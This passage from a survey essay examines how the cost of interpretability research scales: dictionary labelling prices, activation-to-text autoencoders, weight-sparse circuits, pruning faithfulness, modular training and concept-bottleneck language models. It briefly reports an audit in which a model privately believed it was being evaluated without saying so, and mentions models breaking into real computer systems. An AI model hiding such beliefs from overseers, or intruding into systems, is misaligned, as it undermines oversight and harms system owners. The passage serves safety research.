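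Choosing the data differently also involved a trade-off. When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations as far apart as possible instead of at random, labels scored better in 79% of the comparisons, but the autoencoders rebuilt ordinary activations less accurately. Someone who mainly wants readable features might accept the lower accuracy.

### What a label costs

Labelling, which researchers now usually leave to a language model, is the part of the work with the clearest prices. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of one label:

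cost = P_in × (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out × T_out.

P_in and P_out are the labelling model's prices per input and output token. T_prompt is the length of the instructions and worked examples, T_feature is the length of the feature's own texts, and T_out is the length of the answer. Labelling every feature in one set for GPT-2, a small language model, would cost about $65 with GPT-4o-mini and about $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o. Two other labelling methods would cost $54 and $68 with GPT-4o-mini.

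N doesn't appear in the formula, so the price per label is the same for a dictionary with 12 million live features as for one with a thousand. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, the feature's texts 500 and the answer 50. At the prices in *Semantic Regexes*, a label costs about 0.04 cents with GPT-4o-mini and 0.7 cents with GPT-4o. Labelling all 12 million features would cost about $4,900 with GPT-4o-mini or $81,000 with GPT-4o.

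Splitting could make labels somewhat more expensive. To give each of eleven San Francisco features a different label, the labelling model would also need texts for the other ten. In the example, that adds 5,000 tokens and raises the price with GPT-4o-mini to about 0.12 cents. This added cost is the *bD* term from the argument about neighbours, and it stays small if each feature has only a few close neighbours.

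Before anyone can label a feature, a computer has to run the model over a large body of text and record what activates each feature. According to *FADE* (2025), larger dictionaries make this step more expensive in total but cheaper per 1,000 features. Part of the cost is fixed, because the model has to process the text only once, however many features the researcher records. This step took an estimated 4,920 GPU hours across all the experiments in *FADE*, or about $4,900 at an assumed $1 an hour.

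The marginal cost of a label, in money, is tiny and roughly constant, while the fixed cost of the dictionary is large and grows with its size. Reading the labels also takes time. At five seconds each, 12 million labels would take one person more than eight working years to read, before tracing or checking anything. Templeton and colleagues think the number of features and circuits would be a challenge even if researchers solved all the other problems.

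### When a dictionary is worth its fixed cost

Templeton and colleagues report that once a dictionary exists, finding the right feature for a given purpose usually takes only one or a few prompts. In a few case studies, they built probes from the same few examples they had used to find a feature. They couldn't interpret any of the probes from the texts that activated them, and most of the probes failed to change the model's behaviour as intended.

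Dictionaries have done less well in larger comparisons. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two. Kantamneni and colleagues set up 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, even when examples were scarce. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and several simple methods beat the autoencoder, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. One likely reason is that an autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information from the original activations.

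Peng, Movva and their co-authors argue that dictionaries are useful when people don't know which concept they are looking for. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline. The answer might be "surprise", a familiar concept that the researcher wouldn't have thought to build a probe for. On this view, the fixed work of building a dictionary yields a list of candidate concepts. Someone who already has fifty concepts to check could build fifty probes instead.

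### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools don't use a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into an activation. Both copies receive a higher reward the closer the result is to the original activation. The description has to carry the information from one copy to the other, which encourages it to reflect what was in the activation.

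This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, but in tests on three Claude models they became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Confirming these cases took separate work with other methods.

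Such a tool only has to be trained once, but both copies are as large as the model, so the compute for training grows with the model. After that, each question requires generating and reading one short text. A description of one activation only has to mention the concepts that matter there, so the reader's work depends more on k, the number of active concepts, than on N. However, the reader has to repeat this work for each activation instead of doing it once per concept. Fifty descriptions that mention Lewisham don't explain everything the model does with Lewisham, and coverage can't be measured without a list of features.

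The Jacobian lens is a tool of this kind that takes less compute. It measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect what the model does later, and averages these effects over many places in a text. This gives one linear map per layer, which turns any activation into a list of words or pieces of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It still needs only one map per layer. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier ones, but they call these results preliminary.

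Anthropic's interpretability team has turned away from trying to explain models completely. For years it mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now focuses more on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining models completely had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving practical, though not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

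These decisions are weak evidence about how the cost of a complete account grows. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency as much as difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have broken into real computer systems, so Anthropic needs to find out quickly the reasoning behind a model's actions. A team might make the same choice even if the cost per concept stayed constant, because there are too many concepts to explain in 18 months.

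Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most neurons in modern networks directly, without extraction. If so, much of the fixed cost of dictionaries would be avoidable.

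## Circuit size in ordinary, modular and sparse networks

Even if Cammarata is right that people can read most neurons directly, they still have to trace how those neurons work together. Researchers usually measure the effort this takes by counting the parts in a circuit. An ideal study would train networks that hold more and more concepts and measure the size of the circuit for the same behaviour in each. Researchers have instead varied how wide or sparse a network is, or compared a few networks of different kinds, so their results are only indirect evidence of how circuit size changes with the number of concepts.

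### Cutting a circuit out of a network

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are the model's smallest parts, such as single neurons and the channels through which layers pass numbers to each other. Each edge is a nonzero weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects another.

To isolate the circuit for one behaviour, these OpenAI researchers give every node an on-off switch and train the switches, not the weights. Training reduces a combination of the task error and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text, so later nodes receive a typical value that carries no information about the current input. The researchers want the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability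 of about 86%.

This procedure, called pruning, gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, because finding the minimum is intractable in the worst case. It also takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues ran pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task to tune their settings.

A circuit has to be both sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient if the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is frozen. Testing for both is useful because a network can contain two copies of the same mechanism. Either copy is then sufficient, but neither is necessary, and someone who traced only one would wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear when they removed it.

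### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In an ordinary, dense language model, nearly every weight is nonzero. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense models and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

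The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the code defines a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later follow its name with `.add` or `+=`. They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. The circuits passed both tests, and at any given loss on the tasks, those in the sparse model had on average roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense model.

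Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models. A neuron in a dense model with 2,048 channels reads from and writes to all of them, so it has 4,096 edges. If two circuits had the same number of nodes, the one from the sparse model would have fewer edges because most of its weights are zero. Fewer edges still means less work for someone tracing the connections. Leo Gao adds in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights are a simple way to rule out interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features overlap.

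### Twelve nodes that close a string

Python strings can use single or double quotes, but the closing quote has to match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where a quote is. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind it is.

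The second step uses an attention head, which compares a query at the current token with a key at each earlier token and copies a value from the tokens where the two match. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening quote and copies its type, and the model predicts the matching quote. The query seems to be the same for any text. When Gao and colleagues tested the model on all kinds of code, replacing the query with a constant raised the loss only about a sixth as much as setting it to zero.

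They also interpreted circuits for two harder tasks. One is deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and the other is a version of the set-or-string task. The table shows how many edges connect the main components of each circuit to the whole model, including edges the circuit doesn't use.

| Task | Main components | Edges | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 4 | 41 | 10 |
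| Count nested brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Remember a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |

The last column is close to D, the number of neighbours a reader has to consider. In the string circuit, only 9 of the 41 edges matter for the task. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could trace this circuit from the weights alone, without examples of the task, but thought the other two circuits would be difficult to trace this way. The bracket circuit also has 59 lesser components with another 1,217 edges, which the researchers left out of their explanation.

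That explanation still gave useful predictions. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat the list as if it were not nested. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability that nobody had traced. If sparse and dense models often share mechanisms like this one, tracing a circuit once in a sparse model could make dense models easier to understand too.

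Each of the three circuits took roughly one researcher-day, which included removing leftover nodes by hand and checking the description of each node. This is one of the few records of human time in the field, but it doesn't show that sparse models save time. Nobody timed the same work on a dense model, and the researchers chose these three tasks because they looked simple. A circuit one sixteenth the size might take much more than one sixteenth of the time to understand, since some of the work, such as designing the checks, doesn't depend on size.

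### Wider, denser or trained for longer

Gao and colleagues didn't count the concepts in their models, but a lower loss is a rough sign of a higher N, because a model that predicts code better has probably learned more concepts. They lowered the loss in three ways, with different effects on the circuits.

| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More nonzero weights, same width | Lower | Larger |
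| More training text | Lower | Usually larger |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |

Training on more text comes closest to adding concepts without changing the network's design, and circuits usually grew with it, as expected from the claim about shared neurons. As width increased, prediction improved and circuits shrank. Each neuron also had fewer nonzero weights, and so fewer neighbours. Tracing may therefore not take more work as N rises if the network gets enough additional neurons. These inferences are weak, because a model can also predict better by making better use of the concepts it already has, and because the same 20 simple tasks provide little evidence about how the circuits for new concepts grow.

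With the additional width, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Shah had called a factor of 100 prohibitive for a network that people understood, and sparse models need at least that much before anyone has traced a circuit. Gao and colleagues don't expect models like theirs ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work.

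They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's node for quote type and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other kind of quote. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect. To save computation, they suggest doing this only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. This would reduce the up-front work because there would be fewer behaviours to explain.

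### Small circuits can be wrong

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The advantage of sparse models is not just a result of counting edges, but it varies by task.

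Drori then tested whether the circuits show what the model really does. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "when Rita went home". Drori changed the answers to nonsense, so that the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the ordinary task. There is no reason to expect the original model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning can create a behaviour that wasn't there through the selection of nodes to switch off.

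Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. In another test, the prompts always mentioned a man and a woman, and the model had to choose the pronoun for the person named first. A circuit can do this by using the first name, or it can take a shortcut and choose the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model chose correctly for 81% of such prompts, so it can't have been using the shortcut.

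The size of a circuit also depends on how researchers switch nodes off. Drori set them to zero, which usually gave much smaller circuits than fixing them at their average values. The pronoun task took ten nodes with zeros and about 100 with averages. That difference is nearly as large as the sixteenfold gap between sparse and dense models, so circuit sizes from studies that use different methods are hard to compare.

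This problem makes the result about width less certain. A wider model gives pruning more nodes to choose from, and so more ways to find a small circuit that happens to work. Circuits could therefore shrink as models grow even if the models became no easier to understand. Drori didn't test this possibility, and points out that the results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. One commenter on the post suggested switching off random or deliberately difficult subsets of the unused nodes instead of all of them at once, which would make errors less likely to cancel out.

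### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and proposes 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters, such as when the current word is `import` or `from`.

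To test a guess, they restore the weight only in the places the guess picks out. This must repair at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else may repair at most 25%. They also reject any guess that covers more than half of the text. The best guess must then pass again on average across ten new samples of text.

In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights passed. Drori trained a sparse model and a dense model with the same design and on the same stories, and 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70M, a small ordinary language model, 0.4% passed. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they differ mainly in sparsity. The exact percentages are less reliable because using a different labelling model could change the results on a single sample by up to 30 percentage points, although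 the order of the four models stayed the same.

A description can pass even if it explains little about what a weight does, because it covers only when the weight matters. The method also misses weights with more complicated roles. The functions use nearby tokens, so they can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

One neuron in the sparse Python model responds mainly to numbers, and a person might simply label it "digits". It has nine nonzero incoming weights, and each received its own description. For example, some weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. The nine descriptions are more precise than the single label, but there is more to read and check.

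This study compares four models and doesn't vary N, but its method gives some idea of how the effort would grow. Testing 100 guesses about one weight can take up to 200 passes through the text, each using the whole model. The computation per weight therefore rises with the size of the model, while the time a person needs to read one description stays about the same.

### Ordinary networks may be less tangled than they look

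The case for sparse training is weaker if dense models already have small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", where the verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers".

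The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice and kept the highest-ranked ones. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 passed the tests of sufficiency and necessity almost perfectly. Circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they measured the output of a whole block of neurons, after the model had mixed their activations together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

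The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. That is at least 100 edges per neuron, compared with about ten for each main component of the sparse model's string circuit. The ratio is rough because the two studies define their parts differently, but it suggests that sparse training mainly reduces the number of connections. Someone studying the dense circuit may need to label only 100 neurons but still has to trace thousands of connections.

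In a second example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The automatic method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's answer as expected. The researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

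N doesn't vary in this study either, but Llama surely holds far more concepts than a small model of Python code, and one piece of grammar still needed only a few hundred neurons. If every concept took part in every behaviour, the circuit would be far larger. Most of the network matters little for this behaviour, as Simon's empty world hypothesis would predict. But this behaviour is simple and very common, and circuits for rare or complicated ones may be larger.

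A rotation can also separate the tasks in a network whose neurons look mixed, and Saha and colleagues measured by how much. They trained networks on 11 tasks from psychology experiments and compared two unrelated ones, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored how cleanly removing part of the activity harmed one task and spared the other. In networks with one type of activation function, removing individual neurons scored 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a more general linear map. In networks with a different activation function, the neurons were already specialised and scored 0.59 without rotation.

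They also separated content from style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models. In one image model, searches using the style part returned images in the same style 16 times as often as searches using the content part. These tests measure what information each part contains. The researchers also removed parts to see which task got worse, but only in the small networks.

Every separation involved only two functions, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to more. If one rotation separates all the functions, they share a fixed amount of work. If every pair requires its own rotation, 11 tasks require 55 rotations and 1,000 tasks require almost 500,000, so the number per task grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Like a probe, the method works only for functions that someone has named in advance.

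### Training networks to form modules

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), part of the research Filan had mentioned to Shah, measures success by how cleanly a network divides into tightly connected groups of neurons. An algorithm divides the network into 12 groups. For each group, the researchers calculate the share of its total connection strength that leads outside the group, then add up the 12 shares. The sum would be 0 for 12 separate networks and about 11 for a network whose connections were unrelated to the groups. Before training, their simplest networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

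Some of this structure could arise by chance, because a few strong weights can make a network look clustered. Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with versions whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Large image classifiers were reliably more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled versions. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, found that removing weights made networks more clustered even when they were trained on random images, from which they could learn nothing. However, these networks were no more clustered than random networks with the same weights.

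Task structure also affected clustering. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to add two handwritten digits shown side by side and give the last digit of the sum, and others to name a single digit from two examples of it. Relative to shuffled versions of themselves, the networks trained on addition were more clustered. This makes sense if each half of the image can have its own group of neurons. The researchers also trained a small network to be more clustered with little loss of accuracy. They measured only connections, so it isn't known whether a person would find the groups easier to understand.

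A network can be more clustered than chance and still be far from modular. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found that the clusters in ordinary trained networks interact a great deal. They added a training penalty on interaction between clusters. In small image classifiers trained this way, the circuits that automated tools found for the different labels were smaller and overlapped less. The number of labels stayed fixed, so the study doesn't show whether the circuits would stay small if the network had to recognise more things.

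Brain-inspired modular training does not require clusters to be chosen in advance. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) assign each neuron a position in space and penalise long connections, since long nerve fibres also use more of a brain's resources. Training periodically swaps two neurons if this shortens their connections. A network trained on two unrelated formulas split visibly into two parts. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to networks that learn by trial and error and adds ways to detect the modules automatically.

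Modules that look separate can still depend on each other. Liu and colleagues trained a network to do clock arithmetic with 59 hours, and it formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, apparently because the network combines the outputs of all three to produce its answer. Understanding one module perfectly would therefore not be enough to predict what the network does.

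Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this training makes circuits easier to find. The task was to find the neurons that a digit classifier uses to detect circles, as in an 8 but not a 3, and those it uses to detect straight lines. The automated search copies activations from one image to another, one neuron at a time, and keeps the neurons that matter most.

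| | Ordinary network | Brain-inspired training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the circle circuit | 95.4 seconds | 93.8 seconds |
| Time to find the line circuit | 86.5 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Share of connections in the circle circuit | 13.7% | 1.4% |

With modular training, the circle circuit had about a tenth as many connections, but the search for it was only about 2% faster, probably because the search has to try every neuron, however few connections it has. A general penalty on large weights, without any geometry, had already cut the share of connections to 4.5%, so a good part of the reduction came from sparsity alone. Nainani used one small network and two behaviours. Training with swaps took about one and a half times as much memory.

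None of these training methods has been shown to keep the time needed to understand a concept constant as the network grows, and some could reduce that time without changing how it grows. Suppose a network always has 12 modules, and every pair of concepts within a module may interact. With the earlier figures of one hour for a concept alone and 36 seconds for each neighbour, a concept takes 1.8 hours when the network holds 1,000 concepts, compared with 11 hours without modules. At 100,000 concepts, it takes 84 hours instead of 1,001. This is about a twelfth of the time, but it still grows almost in proportion to the number of concepts. To keep the time constant, the network has to add modules as it learns concepts and keep the number of connections between modules small.

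## Language models built around a list of named concepts

Developers can write a list of named concepts first and then train a network to use it, whereas dividing a network into modules doesn't name what the modules do. Koh and colleagues proposed using such a list for classifiers in 2020 and called the design a concept bottleneck. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept is present in the input, and a second part makes the prediction from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might first estimate "red breast" and "thin bill", then compute its score for "robin" as a weighted sum of the estimates. Each training example must be labeled with both the right answer and the concepts that are present.

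In this design, most of the work of finding and labelling concepts happens before training. But the prediction can't use anything missing from the list, and no list covers everything a language model needs. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues therefore added a set of unnamed variables to carry the remaining information.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that has both kinds of variable. They conclude that, by their measures, such models become easier to understand as they grow. They work at Guide Labs, which builds such models, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

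### Making and applying the list

To make the list, the developers had a language model tag 44 million short passages of web text, science, mathematics and code, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't fit together. The language model named the remaining clusters, and the developers merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 entries. Nearly all describe the content of a text, and a few describe its tone or the groups of people it mentions.

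They then trained a smaller network, the annotator, to recognise these concepts, and ran it over 1.5 trillion tokens. Another language model rated a sample of the annotator's labels from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is only weakly present. The average was 2.94, which means that many of the labels Steerling-8B learned from fit the text only loosely.

Nine volunteers checked a small sample of the list. They saw the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the concept's name. They reported a recognisable concept in 55% of their answers and no concept in 17%. In a second round, people rated names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them. The language model's names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people scored 3.50. The language model therefore names concepts about as well as a person does, but some entries in the list may not be clear concepts.

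Labelling took about 5% as much computation as training Steerling-8B, which took 7.6 × 10²² operations. This estimate uses the rule of thumb that running a network takes two operations per parameter per token, and assumes that the tagging model processed 1,000 tokens for each passage. The annotator, with about 0.6 billion parameters, needed around 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, and the tagging model, with 24 billion, would have needed another 2.1 × 10²¹.

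Most of this work stays the same however long the list is. Once the annotator has processed a passage, it scores each concept with a single inner product of 1,024 numbers, which takes almost no time. A longer list therefore means less labelling work per concept, as long as the text contains enough examples of the rarer ones. Human checking, however, grows in proportion to the list. At one minute per name, checking the whole list would take 562 hours, and checking a list ten times as long would take 5,620.

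### One output score as a sum

A language model's last layer produces a hidden state, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model converts it directly into a score for every possible next token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The concept module computes the first part by estimating a probability for each of the 33,732 named concepts, multiplying each concept's direction by its probability, and adding up the results. It computes the second part the same way, using 101,196 directions that the model learns without labels, and the residual is whatever remains.

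The step from hidden state to score only multiplies and adds, so each score is the exact sum of the contributions from the known concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual. If the token "Lewisham" has a score of 10, for example, the known concepts might contribute 4, the discovered concepts 5 and the residual 1. The 4 might consist of 3 from "London boroughs" and 1 from "local government". In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones count at each position. Someone reading a prediction has at most 160 concepts to consider, however long the list is, though that may still be more than people can use at once.

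The three parts always add up to the hidden state, even if the concept estimates are meaningless, because the residual is defined as the hidden state minus the other two parts. Whether the split means anything depends on training, which rewards the model for predicting text, detecting the labelled concepts, using the discovered concepts to cover what the labelled ones miss, and keeping the labelled and discovered parts unrelated. Training also removes the residual at random so that the model can't rely on it too much.

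The sum also explains only the last step. It can show that "London boroughs" raised the score for "Lewisham", but not how the 32 layers before it detected that concept in the text. Madsen and colleagues say that they don't claim the whole model is understandable. Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that one readable layer isn't enough to trace a bad output back to the computation that caused it, and that models need several such layers. But Yang concedes that most existing systems of this kind have small networks and handle only one narrow task. Tracing a concept to its causes is as hard in Steerling-8B as in an ordinary network.

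Developers can check a concept by adding its direction to the hidden state and seeing whether the model starts writing about it. At first, roughly a third of the concepts in the test never became active, however strongly the developers added their directions. After extra training for this purpose, a combined score for the concept's presence and the quality of the text rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 before the extra training.

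### Larger models with the same list

Madsen and colleagues compared four families of models. Two were ordinary language models, which predict one token at a time, and two were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in blocks of 64. One family of each type had the concept module. Steerling-8B belongs to the diffusion family with the module.

The paper describes its study as covering three orders of magnitude of computation. The budgets it lists for models with the module run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, so its results test predictions far outside the range of the smaller models.

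Madsen and colleagues describe the module's effect on the scaling exponents as small and fixed for each type of model. In ordinary language models, the module changed the exponent relating loss to computation from −0.060 to −0.070. At these exponents, 100 times as much computation lowers the loss by 24% without the module and by 28% with it. This difference probably isn't a real advantage for the models with the module. Including the full list makes the losses of the smallest models unusually high, so the later improvement looks steep.

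The concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues project a share below 1% for the largest models, assuming the list of concepts stays the same length. By their formulas, each named concept in Steerling-8B takes 8,192 parameters, twice the width of the layer, because it needs one set of weights for detection and another for its direction. Each discovered concept takes only 512, because the discovered concepts share a compressed set of directions.

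Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. In a model with 100 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B and four times its width, the module would take up about 0.15% of the parameters with the present list. With a list 100 times as long, and still three discovered concepts for each named one, it would take up about 13%. The number of parameters per named concept grows with the width of the layer and depends on N only if a longer list requires a wider layer.

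On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. Guide Labs estimates that training those models took 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap was wider after Steerling-8B was trained to follow instructions, when it scored 33.6% against an average of 45.4% for five other models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the other models also had different training data. A better test would compare Steerling-8B with a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module.

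### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues used four measures. Concept loss is the error in detecting labelled concepts in new text. Independence loss measures how much the known and discovered parts overlap. Concept contribution is the share of a score's total size that comes from known and discovered concepts rather than from the residual. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes match the concept's name.

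All four measures improved with computation in both types of model. A formula based on computation alone had an R², the share of the variation between models that the formula accounts for, of between 0.49 and 0.75. With separate terms for parameters and data, R² rose to between 0.62 and 0.94, though some increase was expected because the second formula has five adjustable numbers and the first has three. Larger models mainly improved concept loss and independence loss, while more data mainly improved alignment.

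| Measure | Better | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that independence loss was better than predicted, which is true of the prediction from computation alone. But the formula that better fits the smaller models predicted 0.62, and the measured loss was two and a half times that. Instruction training then raised the loss to 2.86.

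Concept loss is hard to judge because it averages over the whole list, and nearly every concept is absent from any one passage. In one evaluation, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per passage. If that is typical, a program that didn't read the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 is therefore weak evidence that it detects concepts well.

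The study also provides little evidence about the effect of N, because every model had the same 33,732 named concepts. Width grew from 320 in the smallest models to 4,096 in Steerling-8B, so the number of named concepts per dimension fell from 105 to about 8. Guide Labs suggests that larger models separate concepts better because they have more room, which fits the claim that crowding makes concepts harder to understand. Gao and colleagues similarly found that their circuits shrank in wider networks.

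Only one trial varied the number of discovered concepts, using models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Raising that number from three times the length of the named list to five times made no measurable difference, though it increased the total of named and discovered concepts from about 135,000 to 202,000. A direct test would keep the width and the data fixed, lengthen the list of named concepts, perhaps from 1,000 to 100,000, and measure how well people understand the same 1,000 concepts as the list grows.

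### Unnamed parts and leakage

A concept contribution of 0.876 means that about 12% of a score's size comes from the residual. The other 88% includes both named and discovered concepts, so the measure doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through the named ones. There are three times as many discovered concepts as named ones, and anyone who wants to understand the discovered concepts has to label them after training, much like the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

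When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a smaller model, concept contribution rose to 1 by definition, but accuracy on a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. They kept the residual, although a model limited to its concepts would have been easier to explain.

Even the named concepts can mislead a reader, because a concept variable can carry information that its name doesn't describe. This is called leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" is then correct, but a reader who assumes the variable represents only sports will misunderstand why the model gave its answer.

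Leakage is possible because each estimate is a number between 0 and 1, which can hold more information than a yes or no. If "sports" were 0.8 for men's matches and 0.9 for women's, the model could use the difference. The usual remedy is to replace the model's estimates with the true labels during part of training, which removes the hidden information. When the developers phased out the true labels completely in a small trial, alignment stalled at about 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. Performance on ordinary tests didn't change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The developers also phased out the labels in a later stage of training Steerling-8B, because a model in use has no true labels, but alignment held at 3.77.

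None of the four measures tests for leakage directly. Independence loss picks up only linear relationships, and it compares the whole known part with the whole discovered part, so it can't detect whether "sports" carries information about another concept on the same list. Checking every pair of named concepts for leakage would take about 569 million comparisons, and the number per concept would grow with the length of the list. The work of checking one concept may therefore still grow linearly with the number of concepts, which the list of separately named concepts was meant to avoid.

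A longer list might also reduce leakage. In *Federated Concept-Based Models*, Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues (2026) corrected individual concepts in small networks and observed how the other predictions changed. The results were less stable in networks that had learned only a few labelled concepts. They suggest that these networks may have stored information about missing concepts in the concepts they had learned, and that each correction erased it. If so, giving a missing concept its own variable could make the existing concepts easier to interpret.

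### Adding a concept after training

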